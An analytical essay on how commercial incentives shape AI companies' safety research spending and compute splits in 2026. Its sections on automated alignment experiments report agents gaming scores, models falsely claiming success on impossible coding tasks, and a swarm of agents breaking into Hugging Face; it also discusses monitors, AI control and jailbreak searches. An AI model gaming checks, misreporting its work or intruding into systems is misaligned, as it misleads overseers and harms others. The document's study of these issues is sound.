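In the summer of 2026 the US government twice kept a leading company's best model away from most of its customers. On June 12 it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

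Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise and block such requests, and a federal testing centre reviewed the safeguards before the US lifted its export controls. The classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 returned on July 1. A few days earlier, the government had let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, its strongest model for cybersecurity, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Fortune (2026).

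Anthropic's sales averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of the year. If the suspension had reduced them by a tenth for 19 days, the company would have lost about $170 million, so spending a lot on safety research to prevent a suspension like this makes commercial sense.

OpenAI had to delay the general release of GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it began with a preview for selected partners on June 26, and Sam Altman told staff that officials would approve access customer by customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. A federal centre ran extra tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout after safety testing*. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after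 US government approval*, describes it as the first leading US model to clear such a process.

OpenAI had prepared with a large automated safety research project, using its own models to search for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that defeat a model's safeguards across many different prompts. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) puts the effort at more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100s, a chip from 2020, or the equivalent on newer chips. Only 80 A100s could do that in a year. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, it would cost $1.4 million, less than 1% of the loss imagined above for Anthropic. A company with a very strong incentive to do safety research may still use little compute on it if a modest amount is enough to get the model approved.

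In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim writes that the government's concern in both cases was hacking, and he considers the arrangement effectively a licensing regime. Hashim supports the government's decision to act but notes that it had not defined what makes a model safe to release. Without that standard, a company can't tell which research will earn approval. Officials reportedly raised no objection when Anthropic told them it planned to release Fable, and The Decoder suggests that the company's quarrel with the Pentagon may have contributed to the later order. Other companies could conclude that they need better cyber filters, or just that they need to stay on good terms with the government.

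Release approval also does little to restrict models that a company uses only internally. The June order did stop Anthropic's non-citizen staff from using the two models, but the GPT-5.6 review was about customers' access, so OpenAI could presumably have used the model for its own research throughout. This incentive therefore does least to encourage work on aligning the agents that do a company's research.

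### Reputation and hiring

*Why AI safety should be for profit*, a 2026 forum post, argues that a company can make being trustworthy part of its commercial strategy. The post cites Anthropic's refusal to remove safeguards when the US Secretary of War demanded it, which put a $200 million contract at stake. The contract was worth about 1% of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026, so the refusal may have paid for itself if it impressed enough other customers. It's hard to tell whether it did, because the company's sales were already growing quickly.

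A good reputation also helps with hiring. Customers rarely notice progress in interpretability, but Delaney and colleagues point out that technical experts do, and publishing impressive work may make them easier to recruit. Companies therefore have a reason to fund research that no customer has asked for.

Companies can also pay to appear serious. In the same newsletter as Hashim's piece, Celia Ford describes economists and philosophers leaving universities for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where the pay can be several times higher. Some critics call this "ethics-washing". Ford herself worries that experts who might have criticised the companies from outside will drift toward their employers' views. Their work may still be valuable, but the companies' reputations benefit as soon as the hires are announced, before the experts have found anything.

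### What outsiders would notice

All of these incentives depend on someone outside the research team noticing when safety work is missing. Delaney and colleagues categorised 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and added two categories that had no papers. The table orders the categories roughly by how soon an outsider would notice a gap. This order draws on Delaney and colleagues' account of the incentives but is partly a judgement.

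| Safety research | Who would notice its absence | Share of the 80 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Better human feedback | Customers, within a conversation or two | 39% |
| Robustness, including resistance to misuse | Customers, regulators and the press | 13% |
| Safety evaluations (tests for dangerous properties) | Regulators, before release | 11% |
| Honesty | Customers, if they catch a false answer | 4% |
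| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | Regulators, after a leak or misuse | 3% |
| Interpretability | Specialists and possible recruits | 24% |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | Victims, who may not know whom to blame | 0% |
| Control of untrusted models | Mostly the company itself | 0% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Hardly anyone, until models are more capable | 4% |
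| Model organisms | Hardly anyone | 1% |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's AI methods) | Hardly anyone, for years | 3% |

The first five categories account for 55 of the 80 papers, and the last five for six. Wehner's scores for company incentive show a similar pattern, with dangerous capability tests highest among the safety areas and alignment theory lowest. Incentives also vary within the largest category. It includes human feedback of the kind that improved GPT-3, but also debate, in which two AI models criticise each other's arguments so that a person can judge questions too hard to settle alone. Debate matters most for systems well beyond today's, and Delaney and colleagues expect companies to favour methods that are nearly ready to use, because these bring returns sooner and more reliably.

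Interpretability is an exception to the pattern, since it accounts for almost a quarter of the papers although few customers would miss it. Anthropic wrote most of them, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this better than commercial incentives in general. If so, people who care about a problem can get research on it funded even when there is little commercial incentive.

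The paper counts are a rough guide at best. Companies keep some research secret, especially on robustness, where publishing a defence can help attackers get around it. The counts also stop in 2024, before agents did much of the companies' research. Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would take up AI control if outsiders showed that it worked, but expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to stay neglected. Multi-agent safety may have better prospects now, since a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 and was easily traced to the company.

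Automated research could also strengthen the commercial case for some alignment work. If a company relies on thousands of agents for its own research, agents that cheat on experiments or misreport results will waste its compute, so it has a commercial reason to fix this even if nobody outside ever finds out. But it can act only on failures it detects. An agent that behaved well under every test while concealing other goals would look like an excellent product, and the company would have no commercial reason to pay for research that could detect those goals.

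Regulators face the same difficulty when companies write the tests. Delaney and colleagues note that a company may prefer evaluations that its models will pass. Hiring outside testers only partly solves this, because they may win more business by being lenient.

Strauss and colleagues think that companies give too much attention to alignment and testing before release, and too little to the harm models do in everyday use. This could be true even if commerce also leads companies to neglect long-term alignment, because it mainly rewards research that improves the model a company is about to sell. Companies have little commercial reason to study the harm done by a product that is selling well, or the dangers of a model that nobody has built yet.

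### Does outside safety work add anything?

Governments and charities may achieve very little by funding the kinds of safety research that companies already pay for. The argument is that a company keeps spending on safety until another dollar there brings in no more profit than another dollar spent on capabilities. If an outsider does some of the profitable safety work for free, the company's next dollar of safety spending earns less, so the company moves money to capabilities until the two returns are equal again.

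Suppose three rivals would each spend $100 million on stopping jailbreaks, and a charity pays for $20 million of the same work and publishes it. Each company can now get the protection it wanted for $80 million. The charity has bought no extra protection, and it has freed as much as $60 million across the three companies, much of which will probably go to capability research.

A second version of the argument concerns accidents. Visible accidents alarm companies, governments and the public, who respond with more safety work. The Hugging Face break-in prompted one such increase. The extra work leads to fewer accidents, so people relax and the effort falls again. On this view, outside work that prevents small, visible accidents may just delay the effort those accidents would have prompted. Such prevention could even be slightly harmful if the world needs a serious warning before it will act.

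The argument's author allows several exceptions. Ambitious alignment research that would help only with much more powerful models doesn't replace work companies would have done anyway, and it doesn't hide today's warning signs. The same is true of political advocacy and research on how to verify an international treaty. Demonstrations of misalignment can raise awareness of the risk, and control becomes essential once models could take over without it. The author also sees value in having people inside companies who care about catastrophe, because they may stop a company from covering up a problem with a superficial fix. Some companies may also spend more on safety than profit alone would justify.

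The argument is a simplified model without data, and full replacement is an extreme case. It would happen only if the outside work were exactly what the company would have done and the company's demand for safety stayed fixed. Demand can grow, however. Once researchers had shown that training models on human feedback worked, companies spent far more on it because customers wanted the result. An outside test could also increase demand if regulators required models to pass it. Replacement is most likely for routine work on problems that companies are already trying to solve, such as patching the latest jailbreak.

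If AI agents let a company stop jailbreaks with a tenth of the compute, it can still satisfy its customers and regulators and give the compute it saves to capability research, where a better model always brings in more money. More capable models will need stronger safeguards, which will push safety spending back up, but the company will still aim for whatever level of safety outsiders ask for.

The objection therefore holds for only some kinds of safety research. Commerce may skew what safety researchers work on as much as how much compute they get. A company could triple the compute it gives to safety research and put all of the increase into misuse filters. Its customers would be safer and its next release might come sooner, but it would learn nothing about whether it could trust the agents building its next model.

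## If both kinds of research were equally automatable, how much would an unequal split matter?

Capability researchers and safety researchers measure their progress in different units. A capability team might report that a new model costs 10% less to train, while a safety team might report that a model lies half as often as before. Nobody can say which team made more progress, so "equal progress" between the two fields needs a definition.

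Equal speed-up is the easiest kind of parity to measure. If agents make capabilities and safety research each ten times as fast as in 2024, the two have kept pace in this sense, even if one was already far ahead.

Comparing the two fields' pace at a given moment requires a common measure, such as compute. If safety research would go three times as fast with as much compute as capability research gets, its smaller share slows it to a third of that pace.

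Timing matters most for preventing a catastrophe, because people need to know how to make a model safe before they build it. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the capabilities that people can handle safely the "safety range". For this range to keep up with the capability frontier, safety research has to extend it fast enough or developers have to hold the frontier back. Safety results could therefore come too late even if safety research became ten times as fast, or come in time even if it were much slower than capability research.

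### A ten-to-one split

A simple formula shows how much the split of compute matters:

pace = productivity × (share × total compute)^ε

The share is the fraction of the company's compute that goes to a field. Productivity covers everything else, including how good agents are at the work. The exponent ε is the compute elasticity, the percentage by which research speeds up when its compute rises by one percent. Doubling a field's compute doubles its pace if ε is 1, but raises it by only 41% if ε is 0.5. One common reason to expect such diminishing returns, given in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is that researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

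Suppose a company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers, and its agents are equally productive in both fields. Capability research then goes 10^ε times as fast as safety research. The table shows this ratio for three values of ε, and what happens if the company moves five percentage points of its compute from capability to safety research.

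| ε | Capability pace ÷ safety pace | The same ratio after the move | Change in capability pace | Change in safety pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4.5 | −10% | +100% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.1 | −5% | +41% |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.6 | −3% | +23% |

For every ε in the table, the move helps safety research far more than it hurts capability research, because it doubles safety research's chips while taking only a tenth of capability research's. A company with a very lopsided split can therefore speed up safety research a lot without slowing capability research much, although even a small slowdown may worry a company in a close race.

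Now suppose that automation makes both fields ten times as productive. The ratio between their rates of progress stays the same, as it does if total compute grows while the shares are fixed. But the absolute gap grows. With ε at 0.5, if safety research used to produce one unit of progress a month and capability research 3.2, they now produce 10 and 32, so the gap grows from 2.2 units to 22.

If automation speeds up both kinds of research equally, each new model arrives sooner but with as much safety research behind it as it would have had without automation. If that amount would have been enough then, it is still enough. The exception is work that agents can't speed up, such as watching how customers use a model for six months.

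In the comments on the forum post *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment*, one reader suggested that it could be enough for a company to keep spending 5% of its resources on alignment, because its alignment workforce would become more capable as the problem became harder. The post's author thought 5% might be enough but probably wouldn't be, since alignment may be too hard to solve before superintelligence arrives. Another commenter questioned whether a company would keep the share at 5%, since it might pay for alignment research only when misalignment was visibly hindering capability research.

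The ratio gets worse if safety research's compute shrinks relative to capability research's, which can happen without a cut to the safety budget. If the company in the example doubles its total compute and gives all the new chips to capability research, the safety team keeps all its chips, but its share of total compute falls from 5% to 2.5% while capability research's share rises from 50% to 75%. At an ε of 0.5, capability research goes from 3.2 times as fast as safety research to 5.5 times as fast.

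### Growing compute and free learning

Gan's work on funding safety compute uses the same pace formula, with ε at 0.5, to model an 18-month takeoff. Gan assumes that total compute doubles every six months and that better AI models make capability research ten times as productive by the end. Together, these changes make capability research 28 times as fast at the end as at the start.

Giving capability research a smaller share of compute delays it less when total compute is growing. Halving the share slows the research to about 71% of its original pace. If total compute were constant, this would lengthen the takeoff by 7.5 months. In Gan's scenario, where compute grows, it lengthens the takeoff by only 4.1 months, because the slowed company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

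The calculation adds up research capacity, meaning compute raised to the power ε, over time. With compute doubling every six months and ε at 0.5, capacity doubles every 12 months, so the total accumulated by month t is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1, which is 1.83 at month 18. A company with half the share has 1/√2 times the capacity, so it reaches the same total when 2^(t/12) − 1 is 2.59, in month 22.1. By the same method, taking five percentage points from capability research delays the end of the takeoff by about 0.6 months.

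Safety research follows a different rule. Compared with its pace at 5% of total compute, it goes at

½ + ½ √(share ÷ 5%)

Half of the learning about safety needs no dedicated compute. For example, a company learns some things just by studying the models its customers already use. Because only the other half responds to extra compute, doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% raises the pace of learning by about a fifth, instead of the 41% it would if all the learning depended on compute. Raising the share from 5% to 50% multiplies the pace by 2.1, instead of 3.2. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that even putting all of a company's compute into safety research would multiply the pace by only 2.74.

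Still, a modest transfer of compute can do as much for safety as a long delay. If the company moves five percentage points of its compute from capability research to safety research, it ends the takeoff with about 25% more safety knowledge. If it instead halves capability research's share and uses the freed compute to serve customers, it ends with about 23% more, because safety researchers get four extra months.

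Most of these inputs are assumptions. Gan calls the ε of 0.5, the 50/5/45 split and the rule for safety learning illustrative, and also assumes the tenfold rise in research productivity. The 18 months again come from the AI Futures Project, which also judged that stricter regulation would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treats that regulation as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to produce that drop.

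The two kinds of research also aren't equally automatable in Gan's baseline. Capability research becomes 28 times as fast, but safety research with a fixed share of compute makes the same progress every month. Its pace depends on its share of the chips, and neither better agents nor more chips overall would speed it up.

Whether safety research is as automatable as capability research matters more than how compute is split between them. Gan measures safety knowledge by how many times it halves the danger. Keeping the final model's risk of catastrophe to about 1.6% per company per month would take about 5.8 halvings. In 18 months, safety researchers achieve about 2.2 halvings with 5% of total compute and would achieve about 4.7 with 50%. Gan doesn't calculate what would happen if safety research sped up in step with capability research, but the equations imply about ten halvings in 18 months,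 even with safety's share still at 5%.

In this scenario, safety research would need only a small share of the compute if agents sped up both fields equally. If they didn't, even an equal share would be too little. The exact figures mean little given the assumptions behind them, but they show how much depends on whether agents can turn compute into safety research at all.

### Ideas, judgement and checking

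Many people doubt that a company can speed up safety research much by adding chips. They think the research mainly lacks good ideas, judgement about which ideas to pursue, and reliable ways to check the results, and that more chips wouldn't provide any of these.

In the formula, this would mean that safety research has a low ε. If ε were 0.1, doubling safety compute would speed up the research by only 7%, and having a tenth as much compute as capability research would make it only about 21% slower than with an equal split. If the sceptics are right, a company does little good or harm by changing how much compute its safety teams get. Safety could still fall behind, but commercial pressure on the compute budget wouldn't be the main reason.

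The elasticity is uncertain even for capability research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily AI companies can replace compute with researchers' labour. In their baseline model the two are good substitutes, but when they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, they found almost no substitution. In that case, a company with many more agents but no more chips for experiments would hardly speed up. It is hard to tell from past data which estimate is right, because companies' research staff and compute grew at the same time (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026).

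Cheap AI labour could help safety research more than capability research if capability research needs huge experiments and safety research mostly needs thinking. A commenter on the forum post argued this, noting that some alignment theory needs no experiments at all. Wehner's forecast also found that pre-training research would be hard to speed up because it is so short of compute. But another commenter quoted Anthropic researchers who had looked for features, the concepts a model represents internally, in Claude 3 Sonnet. Finding all of them with the methods of the time would have taken much more compute than training the model.

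Compute may also come to provide research judgement. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. People would do better on an ordinary sample, since Anthropic chose moments when they had gone wrong, but the models' judgement is improving.

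Checking is a harder problem. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Alignment researchers can't safely release a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves, so they study substitutes, such as weaker models or staged tests, and have to judge what the results mean for the dangerous model. On some fuzzy tasks, people's judgement is wrong in consistent ways as well as uncertain.

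Training agents to satisfy such judges can make the problem worse, because the errors that remain are the ones people are least likely to notice. Agents that share the same training also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all rely on the same assumption and are wrong only when it is false, the chance is 10%. A company could use a lot of compute on extra studies and become more confident that its models are safe without making them any safer.

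Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this could happen even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. They cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. People can catch most such failures today, but they may not be able to when the work is harder to verify.

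People may be able to check the work, but not quickly enough. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by June 2026 Claude was writing so much of Anthropic's code that reviewing it had become the constraint. Suppose people's checking takes up 10% of the time in a capability project and 40% in a safety project, and agents do everything else instantly. The capability project can then go at most ten times as fast as before, and the safety project at most 2.5 times. Extra compute would not close that gap unless agents could also do some of the checking.

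Companies have reasons to get better at evaluating AI's work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith notes that trouble with evaluation also slows capability research and many other profitable uses of AI, so many people will try to fix it. But capability research might become fully automated before they succeed, which would leave too little time for alignment.

### Anthropic's automated alignment experiment

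Anthropic's weak-supervision project, published in April 2026, offers some of the best evidence that compute can be turned into alignment research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used two fairly small language models.

The weak model (the teacher) had about half a billion parameters, and the strong model (the student) had about four billion. In the main task, the teacher labelled which of two chatbot answers was better, often wrongly, and the student had to learn from those labels. A method scored 0 if the student did no better than the teacher, and 1 if the student did as well as it would have with correct labels.

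Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Then nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem for five days. Each had its own workspace and a slightly different suggestion about where to start. They thought up methods, trained models, submitted predictions to a scoring server, and shared findings and code with each other. They reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

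Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive, but called a few alien. One alien idea, which scored 0.75, was to train the student only on the half of the examples where the teacher's label best fitted how the student already grouped similar examples.

The agents had much more working time than the people, who couldn't have worked a combined 800 hours in a week. But this is part of the case for automation, since a company can rent hundreds of extra agent hours far more easily than it can hire two more alignment researchers.

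The results only partly carried over to other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's own training systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They tested only one idea, with a simple scoring method, so a better attempt might work.

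The agents also cheated. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it had the student choose that answer without consulting the teacher. On the coding task, an agent found that it could run the programs it was supposed to judge and see whether they worked. The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the results, but the cheating would have been harder to catch on a problem without a known answer.

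The experiment shows how duplicated work can lower safety research's compute elasticity, but it doesn't measure that elasticity, which would require comparing the same agents with different budgets. When the nine agents started without separate suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the people. Giving each agent its own vague hint was enough to make the extra agents more useful.

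The project's low cost arguably helps the sceptics. Gan puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for the second quarter of 2026 at $5.56 billion. A twentieth of that would have paid for about 15,000 projects at $18,000 each, but it would be very hard to find 15,000 alignment problems that can be scored as clearly as this one. Anthropic says it chose the problem because it was unusually well suited to automation, and Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck is shifting from coming up with and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

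### Ten more alignment failures

Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried a similar approach in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026). They tested it on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. Each method the agents proposed got about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. Separate tests then measured whether the misbehaviour had become less common and whether the model had lost any general ability.

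The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The lowest figure was for sycophancy and the highest was for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how people measure success. The methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method for the same tests. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after about six hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the people were paid $150. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas.

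This time, starting from a human researcher's idea didn't help the agents. Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), suggests that agents may already be able to find good methods of this kind without guidance from experienced researchers. People still chose the misbehaviour and the tests, so the finding applies to the agents' judgement about methods, not about which problems matter.

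The follow-up also made some progress on the failure to carry over to production models. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples. But the score covered just the ten kinds of misbehaviour it was trying to fix, while the full training has to address many others.

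A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. The researchers reported no methods from these attempts. They warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that more determined agents might tamper with the scoring.

Together the two experiments show that more compute can produce progress on alignment problems that people know how to measure. They don't show that it can help with failures nobody has noticed yet, or with ones so rare that no test exists.

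The need for compute could also grow. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train, but some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days. If each trial took two days, the same chip could test about a hundredth as many ideas. The researchers warn that alignment may then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. A safety team that does well with 5% of total compute today might find that share far too small when it has to study agents on long tasks.

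### Who decides what agents work on

Human researchers have some say in what they work on, while an AI agent works on whatever the company assigns it. An alignment researcher may turn down a better-paid job in capabilities research, or threaten to leave if their company abandons safety work.

Automation could therefore make the balance worse even if agents are equally good at both kinds of research and the split of compute stays the same. Suppose a fifth of a company's researchers insist on working on safety, although safety research gets only a tenth as much compute as capability research. Suppose also that the pace of research is proportional to √(researchers × compute). Capability research has four times as many people and ten times as much compute, so it goes √(4 × 10), or about 6.3, times as fast as safety research. If agents replace the people and the company splits them the way it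 splits compute, capability research also has ten times as many agents, so it goes ten times as fast.

The people who remain may also lose influence. *AI safety has 12 months left*, an essay by an investor, argues that a safety researcher's threat to leave matters less once AI can do much of the job, and that safety talent may be scarce for only another 12 to 18 months. The investor also expects companies to keep needing people for safety work. If so, those people could still strongly influence which problems the agents study, as they did in both of Anthropic's experiments, but they would need management to give them the compute.

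Agents are also much easier to reassign than people. A company that wants to double its human safety team may need months to hire, and few of its capability researchers may want to switch. It could move thousands of agents from capabilities to safety, or back, in a day.

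## How do companies divide compute and AI agents today?

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Soni reports that the company analysed more than a billion of the agents' decisions that month, which comes to about 45 an hour per running agent. In September, Anthropic published the agent count along with a measurement of compute, which is the best public evidence of how a company divides such agents between capability and safety research.

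Anthropic also uses compute to monitor the agents. One monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked more than 21,000 decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews records of the agents' work afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 a week reach a person, according to Mint.

### Safety's 6% of research compute

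Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research and development compute for safety work in the week of July 13 to 20. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of that work. Anthropic calls the 6% conservative because it counts projects split evenly between safety and capabilities as capability work.

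How conservative Anthropic's rule is depends on how much compute goes to mixed projects. Suppose that out of every 100 units of research compute, 6 go mainly to safety, 10 serve both aims equally and 84 go mainly to capabilities. Anthropic's rule counts only the first group, so it gives a safety share of 6%. Splitting the mixed work evenly would give 11%, and counting all of it as safety would give 16%. The 10 units are invented, but mixed work can be some of the most valuable research a company does, as with training models on human feedback.

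Larsen and Dean's definition is stricter. They count compute as capability compute if it improves capabilities at all, even when it also improves safety. A project that was mostly about safety but made models slightly more useful could count as safety work under Anthropic's rule but not under theirs. By their definition, Anthropic's safety share would probably be below 6%.

Westover and Sheffield note that the simplest rule, and one of the hardest to cheat, would be to count everything an AI company does as capability work. They reject it partly because a company under a limit on capability compute should be free to use the rest of its compute for safety. They also think it hardly matters how a rule classifies work that uses little compute. That makes sense if the goal is to slow capability research, but such work matters a lot when measuring how much safety research a company does. Business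 Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic similarly cautioned that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power.

The safety share also depends on whether safety work includes running the monitors that watch the agents. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the whole safety share as "safety monitoring", but Infobae's examples are all research. Monitoring makes today's agents safer but doesn't necessarily show how to align the next ones. If monitoring counted, a company could raise its safety share just by running more agents that needed watching. Larsen and Dean avoid part of this problem by listing misuse monitors separately from research.

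Somebody then has to label all the jobs the company's chips run. In Larsen and Dean's proposal, the company logs who owned each research job, which chips ran it and when, and what code and data it used. It converts the different chips into a common unit, sorts the jobs using a mixture of AI and human judgement, and estimates how much of its compute sat idle. Every two weeks or so, it publishes the totals, an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it labelled as non-capability work. It picks these projects at random, with probability proportional to their compute. An outside auditor checks the result.

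Larsen and Dean think that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies were trying hard to cheat. If that means 6% of total compute, the error could be as large as the entire share a company uses for safety research. Such an audit might reliably show that a company had cut capability research from two-thirds of its compute to a fifth, but it would be much less useful for distinguishing a safety share of 4% from one of 7%.

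A week is also a short time to measure, because a large training run may last for months and most of its compute goes to capabilities. Suppose safety teams use 6 units of compute every week, while capability research uses 94 units during a large run and 54 between runs. Safety's share of research compute would rise from 6% to 10% when the run ended, even if nobody had decided to do more safety research.

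Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly and says that outside evaluators working inside the company will monitor them. It expects the numbers to shift if companies coordinate on slowing down. Anthropic measures compute partly because it is relatively easy to check. An auditor can count chips more easily than good ideas, and *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

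### What the agents' 12% means

Anthropic gave a second figure for the same week, 12%, and news outlets disagree about what it measures. Soni reports that safety work used 12% of the compute for research carried out by AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead reports that research carried out by AI, whether or not it concerned safety, used 12% of Anthropic's total compute for AI research.

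Soni's reading is almost certainly right. Mint, Business Today, Infobae and the Israeli newspaper Globes (*אנתרופיק מציגה*) all give the same one. Ghaffary also treats both numbers as safety shares, writing that the safety share was between 6% and 12% depending on the type of research. The EconoTimes article came out more than five weeks after Anthropic's post, and none of the other reports support its reading.

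So in that week, safety's share of compute was twice as large in Anthropic's AI-driven research as in its research overall. This counts against the strong form of the commercial argument, in which companies devote an even larger share of their agents than of their other resources to capabilities.

The safety share of AI-driven research is actually more than twice that of the rest, because the overall 6% includes the AI-driven part. If AI drove a quarter of Anthropic's research compute, only 4% of the other three-quarters would have gone to safety. AI can't have driven much more than half of the research compute, because at half it would already account for all the safety work.

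A weaker form of the argument still holds. Capability and mixed work got 88% of the compute for AI-driven research, more than seven times as much as safety. If the compute elasticity is 0.5 and agents are equally productive in both fields, capability research would go about 2.7 times as fast as safety research with this split, and about four times as fast with the overall split of 94% to 6%.

The 12% may also have more to do with the size of the jobs than with anyone's priorities. Frontier training runs use enormous amounts of compute, and if Anthropic treats them as work that people direct, they lower the overall safety share without affecting the agents' share.

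Suppose half of all research compute goes to one big training run that people direct, a quarter to experiments that agents direct, and a quarter to experiments that people direct. If safety gets 12% of the compute in each set of experiments and none in the training run, its share is 6% overall and 12% for agents, as Anthropic reported. Yet agents are no more likely than people to be running a safety experiment. To rule out this explanation, Anthropic would have to compare agents with people doing experiments of a similar size.

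It also isn't always clear whether a person or an AI agent is directing the work. A researcher might have an idea, ask an agent to write the code and let the agent start a training job that runs for three days. Larsen and Dean propose that the log record which agent started each job, but that agent may not have chosen the job. A loose definition of AI-driven compute would include many jobs that people had planned, and could raise or lower the 12%.

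The 12% also doesn't show how many of the 30,000 agents work on safety, because the compute figure comes from a week in July and the agent count from August. An agent that reads transcripts for signs of deception may also use far less compute than one that trains models all day, so safety's share of the agents could be well above its share of their compute.

### Research compute and total compute

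Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, which excludes the compute used to serve customers. Gan calculates from the accounts that at most 27% of compute spending in 2026 went to serving paying customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that the company's compute spending would double from around $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. Serving customers cost about $2.4 billion of that $9 billion total, or 27%, which is consistent with Gan's calculation.

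If research took 73% of all compute and safety took 6% of that, safety research would get about 4.4% of Anthropic's total compute. This is close to the 5% that Gan assumes in the takeoff model and the 4% for non-capability research in Larsen and Dean's hypothetical example. The estimate is rough because the accounts measure dollars over several months, while Anthropic's snapshot measures compute in one week, and because some of the compute that customers don't use goes to internal uses other than research.

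A company that puts most of its compute into research may still put very little into safety, even compared with a company that puts a smaller share into research. Suppose one company uses 80% of its compute for research and 3% of that research compute for safety, so safety gets 2.4% of the total. If a second company uses only 40% of its compute for research but 10% of that for safety, safety gets 4% of the total.

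Most of a company's research compute goes toward the models it will sell next, so a company that uses a small share of its compute to serve customers is not necessarily resisting commercial pressure.

Proposals for how much companies should spend on safety use another measure, the share of the budget. Gan mentions a 2024 call by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of that, but it is a share of compute. A budget also includes salaries, so safety research that relies on skilled people would make up a larger share of a budget than of compute.

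### OpenAI and the other large developers

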